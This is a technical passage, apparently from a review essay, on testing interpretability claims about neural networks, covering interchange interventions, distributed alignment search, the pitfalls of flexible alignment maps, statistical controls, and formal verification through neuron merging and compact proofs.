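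A wrong hypothesis can also score well on a step that does matter. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small on a logic task whose answer is "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. The hypothesis that the activations at one location store the final answer scored about 78%, but further tests indicated that they store only C.

The score was so high because the wrong hypothesis usually predicts the same answer the network gives. If the location stores only C, a swap combines the base's "A and B" with the source's C, while the hypothesis predicts the source's final answer. These two answers differ only when the source's C is false and "A and B" is true for exactly one of the two inputs. This has a probability of $\frac12 \times 2 \times \frac14 \times \frac34 = \frac{3}{16}$, so the wrong hypothesis should score about 81%.

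### Finding where a variable is stored

A variable may be spread across neurons that also encode other variables. Suppose the adding network has two activations, $a = 3S + 4z$ and $b = 4S - 3z$, and outputs $(7a + b)/25$. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives $a = 21$ and $b = 3$, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives $a = 51$ and $b = 18$. Replacing only $a$ with its source value gives an output of 14.4, and replacing only $b$ gives 6.6. Neither matches the predicted 12, even though the network stores $S$, since $3a + 4b = 25S$.

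We can instead swap only the part of the pair that lies along the direction (3, 4). If $h$ is the list of activations and $\Pi$ projects onto the chosen direction, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \Pi\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This turns (21, 3) into (39, 27), and the output is exactly 12.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions by gradient descent. It runs many swaps, compares the outputs with the high-level model's predictions, and adjusts the directions to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. A variable may take up several perpendicular directions, and in the original method researchers had to choose how many.

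DAS searches only for linear directions. Muratore and Mathis keep this restriction because more flexible alignment maps can fit almost anything, so success with them is weaker evidence for the description.

### Price tags in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed *Boundless DAS*, which also learns how many directions to use. They tested it on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $2.00 and $6.00. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

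They compared four hypotheses about what intermediate values Alpaca stores while computing its answer. A high-level model built on any of the four would solve the task perfectly.

| Stored variable | Best score | Score with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
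| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, if the range is $2.00 to $6.00 and the base price is $1.00, the answer is no. If we swap in "above the lower limit" from another prompt, the answer should change to yes, because $1.00 is also below the upper limit. Swaps like this usually produced the predicted answer, which supports the first two hypotheses. The scores for the other two were not far above those for random directions.

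Swaps worked best around layer 10, a token or two after the price, where each variable took up only 5–10% of the activations. Directions learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked about equally well for $2.51 to $5.51, with scores of 0.94 and 0.95. Directions learned with "yes" and "no" still scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

These transfer tests proved important when Wu and colleagues applied the method to an untrained network with random weights. The method found directions that scored up to 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer, but those directions scored 0% on all the transfer tests.

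The published scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best over many locations and three training runs. The researchers also tested only hypotheses they had thought of. A variable with a low score may still be present, since the search may have missed it or the network may store it nonlinearly.

### Newer results

DAS needs a prediction for every pair of inputs, so researchers usually have to write a complete high-level model first. Muratore and Mathis's method requires only a list of the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. It gets everything else from the network.

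One example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with the options labelled X, C, P and A. The correct option, brown, is second, so the answer is C. Suppose we swap in activations from a question whose fourth option is correct. If those activations store the position of the correct option, the network should now answer A. Writing this rule doesn't require knowing the colour of coconuts or how the network finds the answer.

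On MIB, a benchmark for methods of this kind, their method did about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it tracked the network's own answers, including wrong ones, better than directions trained on the correct answers. That is an advantage if the aim is to describe the network rather than the task. A version also trained for control made the network give a chosen answer, without any source prompt, in 94.8% of new cases. But controlling an answer does not show where the network normally computes it, because an intervention can change an output by an unrelated route.

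Other recent results are much worse. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for directions that store the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. In two versions of a model, swapping the best directions produced the exact predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. These figures are not directly comparable with Alpaca's, because guessing is right about 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task and much less often when the answer is an exact number. But they are far too low to support a claim that those directions store the carry.

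### Descriptions that work for some inputs

An overall score of 70% could mean that a description is nearly right everywhere, or that it is perfect for some inputs and useless for others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for the second pattern in 2021. They took 1,000 examples from a language inference task and linked two examples if the swaps between them worked in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every pair was linked. The test is strict because one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group.

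In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 1 to 10. They then applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to each of its 12 layers to test which values they could swap between inputs. Up to layer 4, they could swap $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, swapping $x + y$ worked better than swapping $y + z$ or $x + z$, probably because the network reads from left to right and can combine $x$ and $y$ before it reaches $z$. But no partial sum worked for all pairs of inputs, so the network seems to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

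Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several high-level models and assign each input to one of them. Some inputs might go to "add $x$ and $y$ first" and others to "$z$ is still separate". The rest go to a trivial model that computes the total directly from the numbers. The trivial model is always right but gives no information about the intermediate steps, so they measure a combination by its *coverage*, the share of inputs assigned to the other models. Requiring higher accuracy generally lowers coverage.

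The clearest figures come from a second task, which has 64 possible logic expressions. When the required accuracy was 100%, no single high-level model covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, every model, alone or combined, covered all the inputs. But 80% is a lax standard, since the wrong hypothesis about "(A and B) or C" scored 78%.

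The combined models have two weaknesses. The algorithm chooses the groups using the same swaps that it then counts as successes, so some of the coverage may be luck. It also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group, so if 48 inputs fall into two groups of 24, half of the ordered pairs are untested.

Li and colleagues address the first weakness by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In one test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores that statement's position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for those in the middle. A classifier using the network's internal features picked out new inputs on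 which 98% of swaps succeeded.

High scores within a group can also be uninformative. In another test, Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that store the language spoken in a city separately from facts such as its country. The directions scored only 14.3% on new examples, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, so directions with no influence would also score well within these groups. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions do not represent language in general.

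### How many swaps are enough

Researchers usually test a sample of the possible swaps, so their score is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies statistical guarantees to it. If we choose the number of swaps $n$ in advance and draw them independently, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true score. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points.

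This margin is too small if we test 100 locations and report only the best. A simple correction divides $\delta$ by 100, which widens the margin to 6.4 points. The margin is also wrong if we keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. For that case, Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often we check it.

The tightest of these intervals work like a series of bets. To test whether the true score could be 90%, suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the result of each swap, at odds that would be fair if the score were 90%. If the score is 90%, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so if the gambler gets there, we can rule out 90% with 95% confidence. We repeat this test for every possible score, and the interval contains the scores that were not ruled out.

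In a test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee simplified a layer of 512 neurons by keeping only the 256 whose activations varied most. The betting method needed 64 swaps to establish that the score was at least 90%, while a simpler method that also allows repeated checking needed 1,141.

The simplified network scored 0.99 when each of the 256 neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Neither score is the correct one, so a score means little without a description of the swaps used.

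Asiaee states that the guarantee covers only the estimate of the score, not whether the score measures the right thing. The imaginary step that computes $xy$ would pass with a certified score close to 100%.

### Which interventions to allow

The strictest test would try every detailed state that matches a summary. As before, $X$ is part of the system, $f(X)$ is its summary and $Y$ is something far away. To pass, setting $X$ to any state $x$ with $f(x) = s$ must have the same effect on $Y$ as the high-level model predicts for setting the summary to $s$.

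Wentworth thinks this is too much to ask of most real systems. Fluid dynamics, for example, divides a fluid into small cells and describes each one by a few averages. If we pushed all the molecules in a cell into one corner, the cell would still contain the same number of molecules, but the fluid would behave quite differently for a while. Nobody expects fluid dynamics to cover this case.

Wentworth's weaker version draws the detailed state at random from those that match the summary. Even with only 100 independent molecules, the chance that all of them are in a given eighth of the cell is about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the corner case has practically no effect. We could also draw from a different distribution, to match how a real machine would intervene.

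Interchange interventions resemble the weaker version because they use only activations that the network produces on real inputs. The result depends on which inputs we draw from. Similarly, the prediction for the merged Markov chain depended on the mixture of hidden states, which a change of policy could alter. Results from random draws also poorly predict what happens when someone chooses the details deliberately, as an attacker does when searching for an unusual prompt.

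*Causal scrubbing*, a related method, allows only swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is true. To test whether a group of activations stores $x + y$, we could copy those activations from (2, 1, 6) into (1, 2, 3). Both have $x + y = 3$, so the output should still be 6. If the group stored the whole total, the output would change to 9. The method's weakness is that a hypothesis in which every detail matters passes automatically, because it allows no swaps.

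### States the network never reaches by itself

Even if both halves of a swap come from real inputs, it may be that no real input produces the combination. Suppose a layer has two activations, $p$ and $q$, and $(p, q)$ is always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). A neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, so it always outputs 0. If we copy $p$ from (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), and the neuron outputs 1. What the network does after that may have nothing to do with how it normally works.

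Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to intervene on a network without producing activations it would not normally have. If the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt2$ from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce new states for nearly any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also found unusual states in practice with three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

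Some of these states are harmless because later layers don't use the unusual part of the activations, so it can't affect the output. But others can make a wrong hypothesis look right. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and changed activations from class B by adding the average difference between the two classes. The network then classified them as A, as expected. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, this happened only because of a neuron that is inactive on every normal input. When they moved the altered activations back into the normal range for class A, the network no longer classified them as A.

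An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the altered activations led to class A in one context and to a third class, C, in another that would not normally lead to C.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues penalize DAS for producing activations far from normal ones with the same variable values. In the price-tag task, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to normal without lowering the score. In a test on artificial data, training with the penalty alone cut a measure of this distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found transferred better to new classes. Activations close to normal can still switch on a hidden neuron, so they also recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from normal ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

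## Ruling out matches that any network would pass

Swapping activations can give the predicted answer because of the alignment map, regardless of what the network itself is doing. The maps in distributed alignment search only pick out directions, but a more flexible map can use any reversible rule to describe a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. If the rule is complicated enough, the translation back can perform the computation that the high-level model attributes to the network.

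Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly, on every possible swap. The theorem has five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
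- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second assumption can fail because a ReLU can erase information. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, if we ignore rounding.

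### How the proof works

The network that adds $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 1 to 10, has 1,000 possible inputs, which we can number so that (1, 3, 5) is number 25 and (4, 5, 6) is number 346. If a layer's activations identify the input, they also determine its number, so a reversible rule can turn them into two coordinates, $u$ and $w$, that both contain the number. For (1, 3, 5), the pair $(u, w)$ is (25, 25).

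Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$. We let $u$ stand for $S$, since an input's number determines its $S$. For input number 25, $S$ is 4. To swap $S$, we replace $u$ with its value for (4, 5, 6), which gives (346, 25). No input produces two different numbers, so the rule can translate this pair into any activations that no input uses. We choose activations that make the rest of the network output 14, as the hypothesis predicts. We can do the same for all 999,000 pairs of different numbers, because activations are real numbers and there are enough unused ones.

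If we had chosen 12 instead of 14, and changed the other pairs to match, every swap would have supported the hypothesis that the network starts with $y + z$. The map is just a table of the hypothesis's predictions, and the network contributes only the ability to output any number from 3 to 30.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, but it shows only that a suitable map exists. Training might not find that map, and a table gives no output for inputs missing from it.

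### Matching an algorithm to models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using small reversible networks, and tested them on Pythia, a family of open language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested stores whether the giver is the person named first or second and outputs the other name.

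Only the two larger of the four model sizes, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. Models with random weights can't do the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's last assumption, and the ability must have come from the map.

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, even on the untrained model. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

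Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind, meaning that both pairs held identical objects or both held different ones. With linear maps, the hypothesis that the network compares each pair separately scored much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With flexible maps, it scored nearly perfectly in all three. But the hypothesis that the network starts by copying the first object scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the necessary information was present but the trained map was too small to use it, so in practice a flexible map does not match every hypothesis.

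### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without flexible maps, many explanations can fit the same network. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. A network could compute XOR by first computing "$A$ or $B$" and "not both", then checking that both are true. It could instead compute "$A$ without $B$" and "$B$ without $A$", then check whether either is true.

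Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations in two ways. First, they tried every circuit within the network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations, or about 45,500 in total. Second, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the algorithms' steps. They found 159 assignments that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

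Some of these explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, while others involve different algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

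These are tiny networks, and nobody can count every explanation of a language model. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments.

### A dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews similar results in AI, where several popular methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

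Its remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, $p$ can't be lower than 1/21, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

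The paper applies this test to *probes*, small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. One set of probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. A random network still preserves information about the words in a review, so a probe can learn to detect words such as "awful". When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

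In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations on their names. Probes on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure, but much of what the probes found was already in the embeddings.

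If an explanation matches the trained network better than it matches random copies, training produced something the method can detect. The explanation may still be wrong, since several rival algorithms could pass the same test. The result also depends on what the researchers randomise. Randomising everything tests for any effect of training, while randomising only the layers tests what those layers add to the initial representation of the tokens.

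### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It copies $x_1$ into a neuron, outputs that neuron's value and ignores $x_2$. In the available data, the two inputs are always equal. A researcher proposes that the neuron copies $x_2$.

The only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we run (0, 0) and swap in the neuron's value from (1, 1), the wrong description predicts an output of 1, and the network outputs 1. The other swaps also succeed, so the wrong description scores 100% with the simplest possible map.

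Adding the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) exposes the mistake. On (1, 0), the description predicts 0 but the network outputs 1. After a swap, the network outputs the source's $x_1$, while the description predicts the source's $x_2$. These agree for half of the sources, so the wrong description's score falls to 50%, while the correct one still scores 100%.

Restricting the wrong description to cases where $x_1 = x_2$ would make its predictions correct, but it would still be wrong about which input causes the output. Testing a wider set of inputs can't rule out every such mistake either. For any finite set of tested inputs, some other network behaves identically on all of them and differently on an untested one. In real text, many things nearly always occur together, such as questions and question marks, and researchers may not think to test them separately.

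Redundant parts of a network cause a similar problem, as an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. A network copies its input $X$ into two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so the circuits "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both" all reproduce the network's behaviour. We can't use simplicity to choose between $A$ and $B$ because they are interchangeable. But if we set $A$ to 0 when $X$ is 1, the "only $A$" circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1. Only the circuit with both neurons correctly predicts the effect of setting each one separately.

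### Limiting the map

The most common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the table in the proof, and the Pythia results suggest that linear maps reflect what a model has learned much more closely than flexible ones do. But linear maps can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no such variable in a large pretrained language model, though other researchers report evidence that language models encode some information nonlinearly.

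*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can match features that have no effect. It adds a neuron with no causal role and considers a direction halfway between that neuron and a direction the network uses.

For example, suppose the output is the sign of an activation $a$, which is 1 or −1, and an idle neuron $d$ is 3 or −3. Let the base be $(a, d) = (-1, -3)$ and the source be $(-1, 3)$. Their difference is (0, 6), whose component along the halfway direction (1, 1) is (3, 3). Swapping along that direction adds this component to the base, giving (2, 0). The output changes from negative to positive, although $a$ was −1 on both inputs and the output doesn't depend on $d$. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the information in $d$. Checking how far the altered activations are from normal ones would catch this case, because $a$ is never 2 on a real input.

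Another response is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. The table for the adding network specifies one of 28 possible sums for each of 999,000 pairs, which takes about 4.8 million bits. A single direction in a small layer might take a few dozen bits. Almost any penalty would rule out the table, but many cases are less clear. If a linear map scores 85% and an eight-layer map scores 99%, it is hard to say whether the extra 14 points justify the extra layers. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide, and they note that earlier debates about the same trade-off for probes didn't settle it. It seems better to report scores for several levels of complexity than to defend one choice.

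### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

The flexible maps for Pythia worked on new prompts if the names had appeared in the maps' training data, but Sutter and colleagues found that they scored low on names that had not. The directions that Boundless DAS found in a random version of Alpaca also failed transfer tests. I think testing on new cases is the most useful of the replies, because we shouldn't expect a map that has memorised its training cases to work on different ones.

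Geiger, Harding and Icard give a more general argument for it. In their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network once we translate its activations into new variables. Whether such a translation exists depends on which translations we allow. They accept that if we allow all of them, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They compare this to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical object to count as running a program.

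Geiger and colleagues do not consider such a match false. The map still shows how to manipulate the network to get any result the algorithm predicts. But the match may be a poor explanation, because people usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who has seen only shapes and faces, and who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down. A map built like a lookup table from the shapes and faces would have no entry for arrows. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we should admit the maps that help to predict new behaviour, and that these may differ between brains and artificial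 networks. This gives researchers a way to test a proposed class of maps, though not a fixed list of admissible ones.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies admissible maps by starting instead with an abstraction already known to hold and examining which changes to the network's representation preserve it.

Testing on new inputs can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every input. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the rival algorithms for it make the same predictions on them. To choose between the algorithms, we would need to test them with more kinds of intervention, and even then more than one might pass.

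### Comparing networks without choosing an explanation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* asks whether two networks work in the same way, which avoids having to choose one explanation. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, it makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then compares the network's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network. The two networks score 1, the maximum, if the variant is the closer match only half the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

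In one test, networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six hand-written methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks per method. Networks that used the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier manual studies had found that the families use different circuits.

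This could save researchers a lot of work, since they could study a small model in place of a large one that works the same way. But they must first find which parts of each model matter. The definition of equivalence also depends on which alignment maps are allowed, so the theorem still applies to it. A high score is evidence that two networks share a method, but it doesn't identify the method.

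### Controls

Before treating a high score as evidence about how a network works, researchers can take these steps:

- Run the whole search on at least 20 random copies of the network, with the same maps and the same number of attempts, and report how many do as well.
- Start with the simplest maps, and report how the score changes as the maps become more flexible.
- Test the match on inputs of a kind that the map's training data did not include, such as new names.
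- Look for facts that always occur together in the data, and create inputs that separate them. If this is impossible, state the condition under which the description holds.
- Give rival algorithms the same search, and report all of those that pass.
- Intervene on parts separately as well as together, in case one part can stand in for another.

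## Bounding the effect of what was left out

Suppose a summary's errors average 0.001 over a large set of test inputs. Every error could be 0.001, or the error could be 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on the rest. The average implies only that an error of 1 or more occurs on at most one input in a thousand, and even that limit doesn't apply to inputs an attacker has chosen.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, measured how misleading random checks can be. They looked for sufficient sets of pixels in images classified by a network. A set is sufficient if no small change to the other pixels alters the classification while the pixels in the set keep their values. Two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, check their sets by trying random changes. When Bassan and colleagues checked every possible change of up to 0.01 per pixel (0.001 for one of the three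 datasets), at most 25% of these sets passed, and in one case none did. However, both methods aim only for sets that are nearly sufficient.

A guarantee about the worst case therefore needs a proof that covers every input at once.

### Merging neurons without underestimating the output

Software engineers often prove that a program never crashes by analysing a simpler program that can do everything the original can do, and possibly more. If the simpler program never crashes, neither does the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies this idea, called *over-approximation*, to neural networks. The method merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. Any upper limit on the smaller network's output therefore also holds for the original.

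Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

To merge the two neurons, we take the larger of the two incoming weights for each input, 3 and −1, and add the outgoing weights, 1 and 2:

$$y' = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2).$$

Because the inputs are never negative, $3x_1 - x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1 - 2x_2$. The merged neuron is therefore at least as active as either of the originals, and $y'$ is never below $y$. (With negative inputs this can fail. At $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, $y$ is 1 and $y'$ is 0.)

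The largest value of $y'$ is 9, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. This proves that $y$ is at most 10 for every input, but it doesn't settle whether $y$ is at most 8. The original network returns only 7 at (1, 0), so this counterexample to the bound of 8 comes from the merging. We can then split a merged neuron and try again, which is called *refinement*. Here, splitting restores the original network, whose maximum is 7, so $y$ is at most 8. In a larger network, each refinement splits off one neuron, preferably one that differs a lot from its merged version on the false counterexample. The proof can succeed while many neurons are still merged.

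The bound is valid even though $y'$ is a poor prediction of $y$ and isn't faithful to the network. The prediction is too high on five sixths of the inputs, and it averages 3.2 while $y$ averages 2.2. It isn't faithful because the network has two neurons that respond to different things.

### Speed and size

In most networks, raising one neuron's activation can push the output up along one path and down along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore split each neuron into as many as four copies, so that each copy can only raise the output or only lower it. They then merge copies of the same kind, using the smaller incoming weights for those that lower the output. Splitting can make the network four times larger before merging shrinks it.

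The method was tested on 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons. One requirement was that a network report no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. With a limit of 20 hours per query, a standard verification program settled 35 of 90 queries by itself and 58 with merging. On the queries that both versions settled, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes.

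On 900 easier queries about whether small changes to an input could change the advice, merging settled 805 and the standard program settled 893. Merging was typically hundreds of times faster when it worked, but repeated refinement can evidently take more time than merging saves.

Bassan and colleagues replace similar neurons with the range of values they can take. In the example, $h_1$ is always between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between $2h_2$ and $2h_2 + 1$. The upper end never exceeds 7, which proves "at most 8" without any refinement. But this bound is looser than $y'$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where it allows $y$ to be as high as 1, while $y'$ gives the correct value, 0. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, in general, if a network merged this way satisfies a rule on every input, so does the original.

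Bassan and colleagues start with 10% of the neurons and add 10% at each refinement. This reduced the time to find a smallest sufficient set of pixels by 36% to 56%. For traffic signs, the average time per image fell from 6.5 hours to 2.8. Their largest network had about 4.2 million weights, around a thousandth the size of a small modern language model. Each guarantee covers only tiny changes to a single image.

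Someone also has to write the requirement as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. This is easy for "report no conflict beyond this distance", but nobody knows how to do it for "never help with a crime".

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

If a network has few enough possible inputs, one can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reason that someone who understands the network should be able to cover many inputs with one calculation. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open.

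In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer. The explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers it has weighted most heavily.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
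|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two more parts of the network | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof relies on a theorem that a network of this kind must be right on the full input if it is right on the simpler inputs built from the largest number, the last number and one other. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The last proof is no shorter than the one before it and guarantees a much lower accuracy.

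A worst-case bound is looser than necessary when it combines situations that can't occur together. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is $f + g$, with $f = 10a$ and $g = -10a + b$, where $a$ is 0 or 1 and $b$ is −1 or 1. The lowest possible margin is −1. If we find the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 for $f$ (with $a = 0$) and −11 for $g$ (with $a = 1$), a total of −11. If we know that $g$ depends mostly on $a$, we can move the $-10a$ over to $f$ before finding the worst cases, and the total is −1 again. A trick of this kind raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

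Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the bound is a useful test of faithfulness. But a proof of 95% accuracy doesn't limit how bad the other 5% of answers can be.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is many small errors with no pattern. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but they could add up to 10. A proof must allow for 10 unless we can show that the errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation for why they do.

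This happened even in the four-number task. One pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern approximates the table very well. To save more work, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of the matrices that the network multiplies to produce the table. They then had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too loose to prove anything useful about accuracy. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases, similar to the cumulant estimates for random networks.

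Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had a similar problem with an MLP layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock with 59 hours. They treat each of the layer's 512 neurons as a rectangle, and the total area of the rectangles approximates the area under a curve, which a formula gives exactly. For the network they studied most closely, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the typical area, but the upper bounds they could prove were 48% to 70%. The proof couldn't take into account that errors partly cancel where some rectangles cover too much of the curve and their neighbours too little. The bounds are still informative, because an error of 100% would be no better than ignoring the curve.

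Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, such as "swap the first two" followed by "reverse the order". Their proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer.
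2. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones.
3. Count the inputs for which the winning margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

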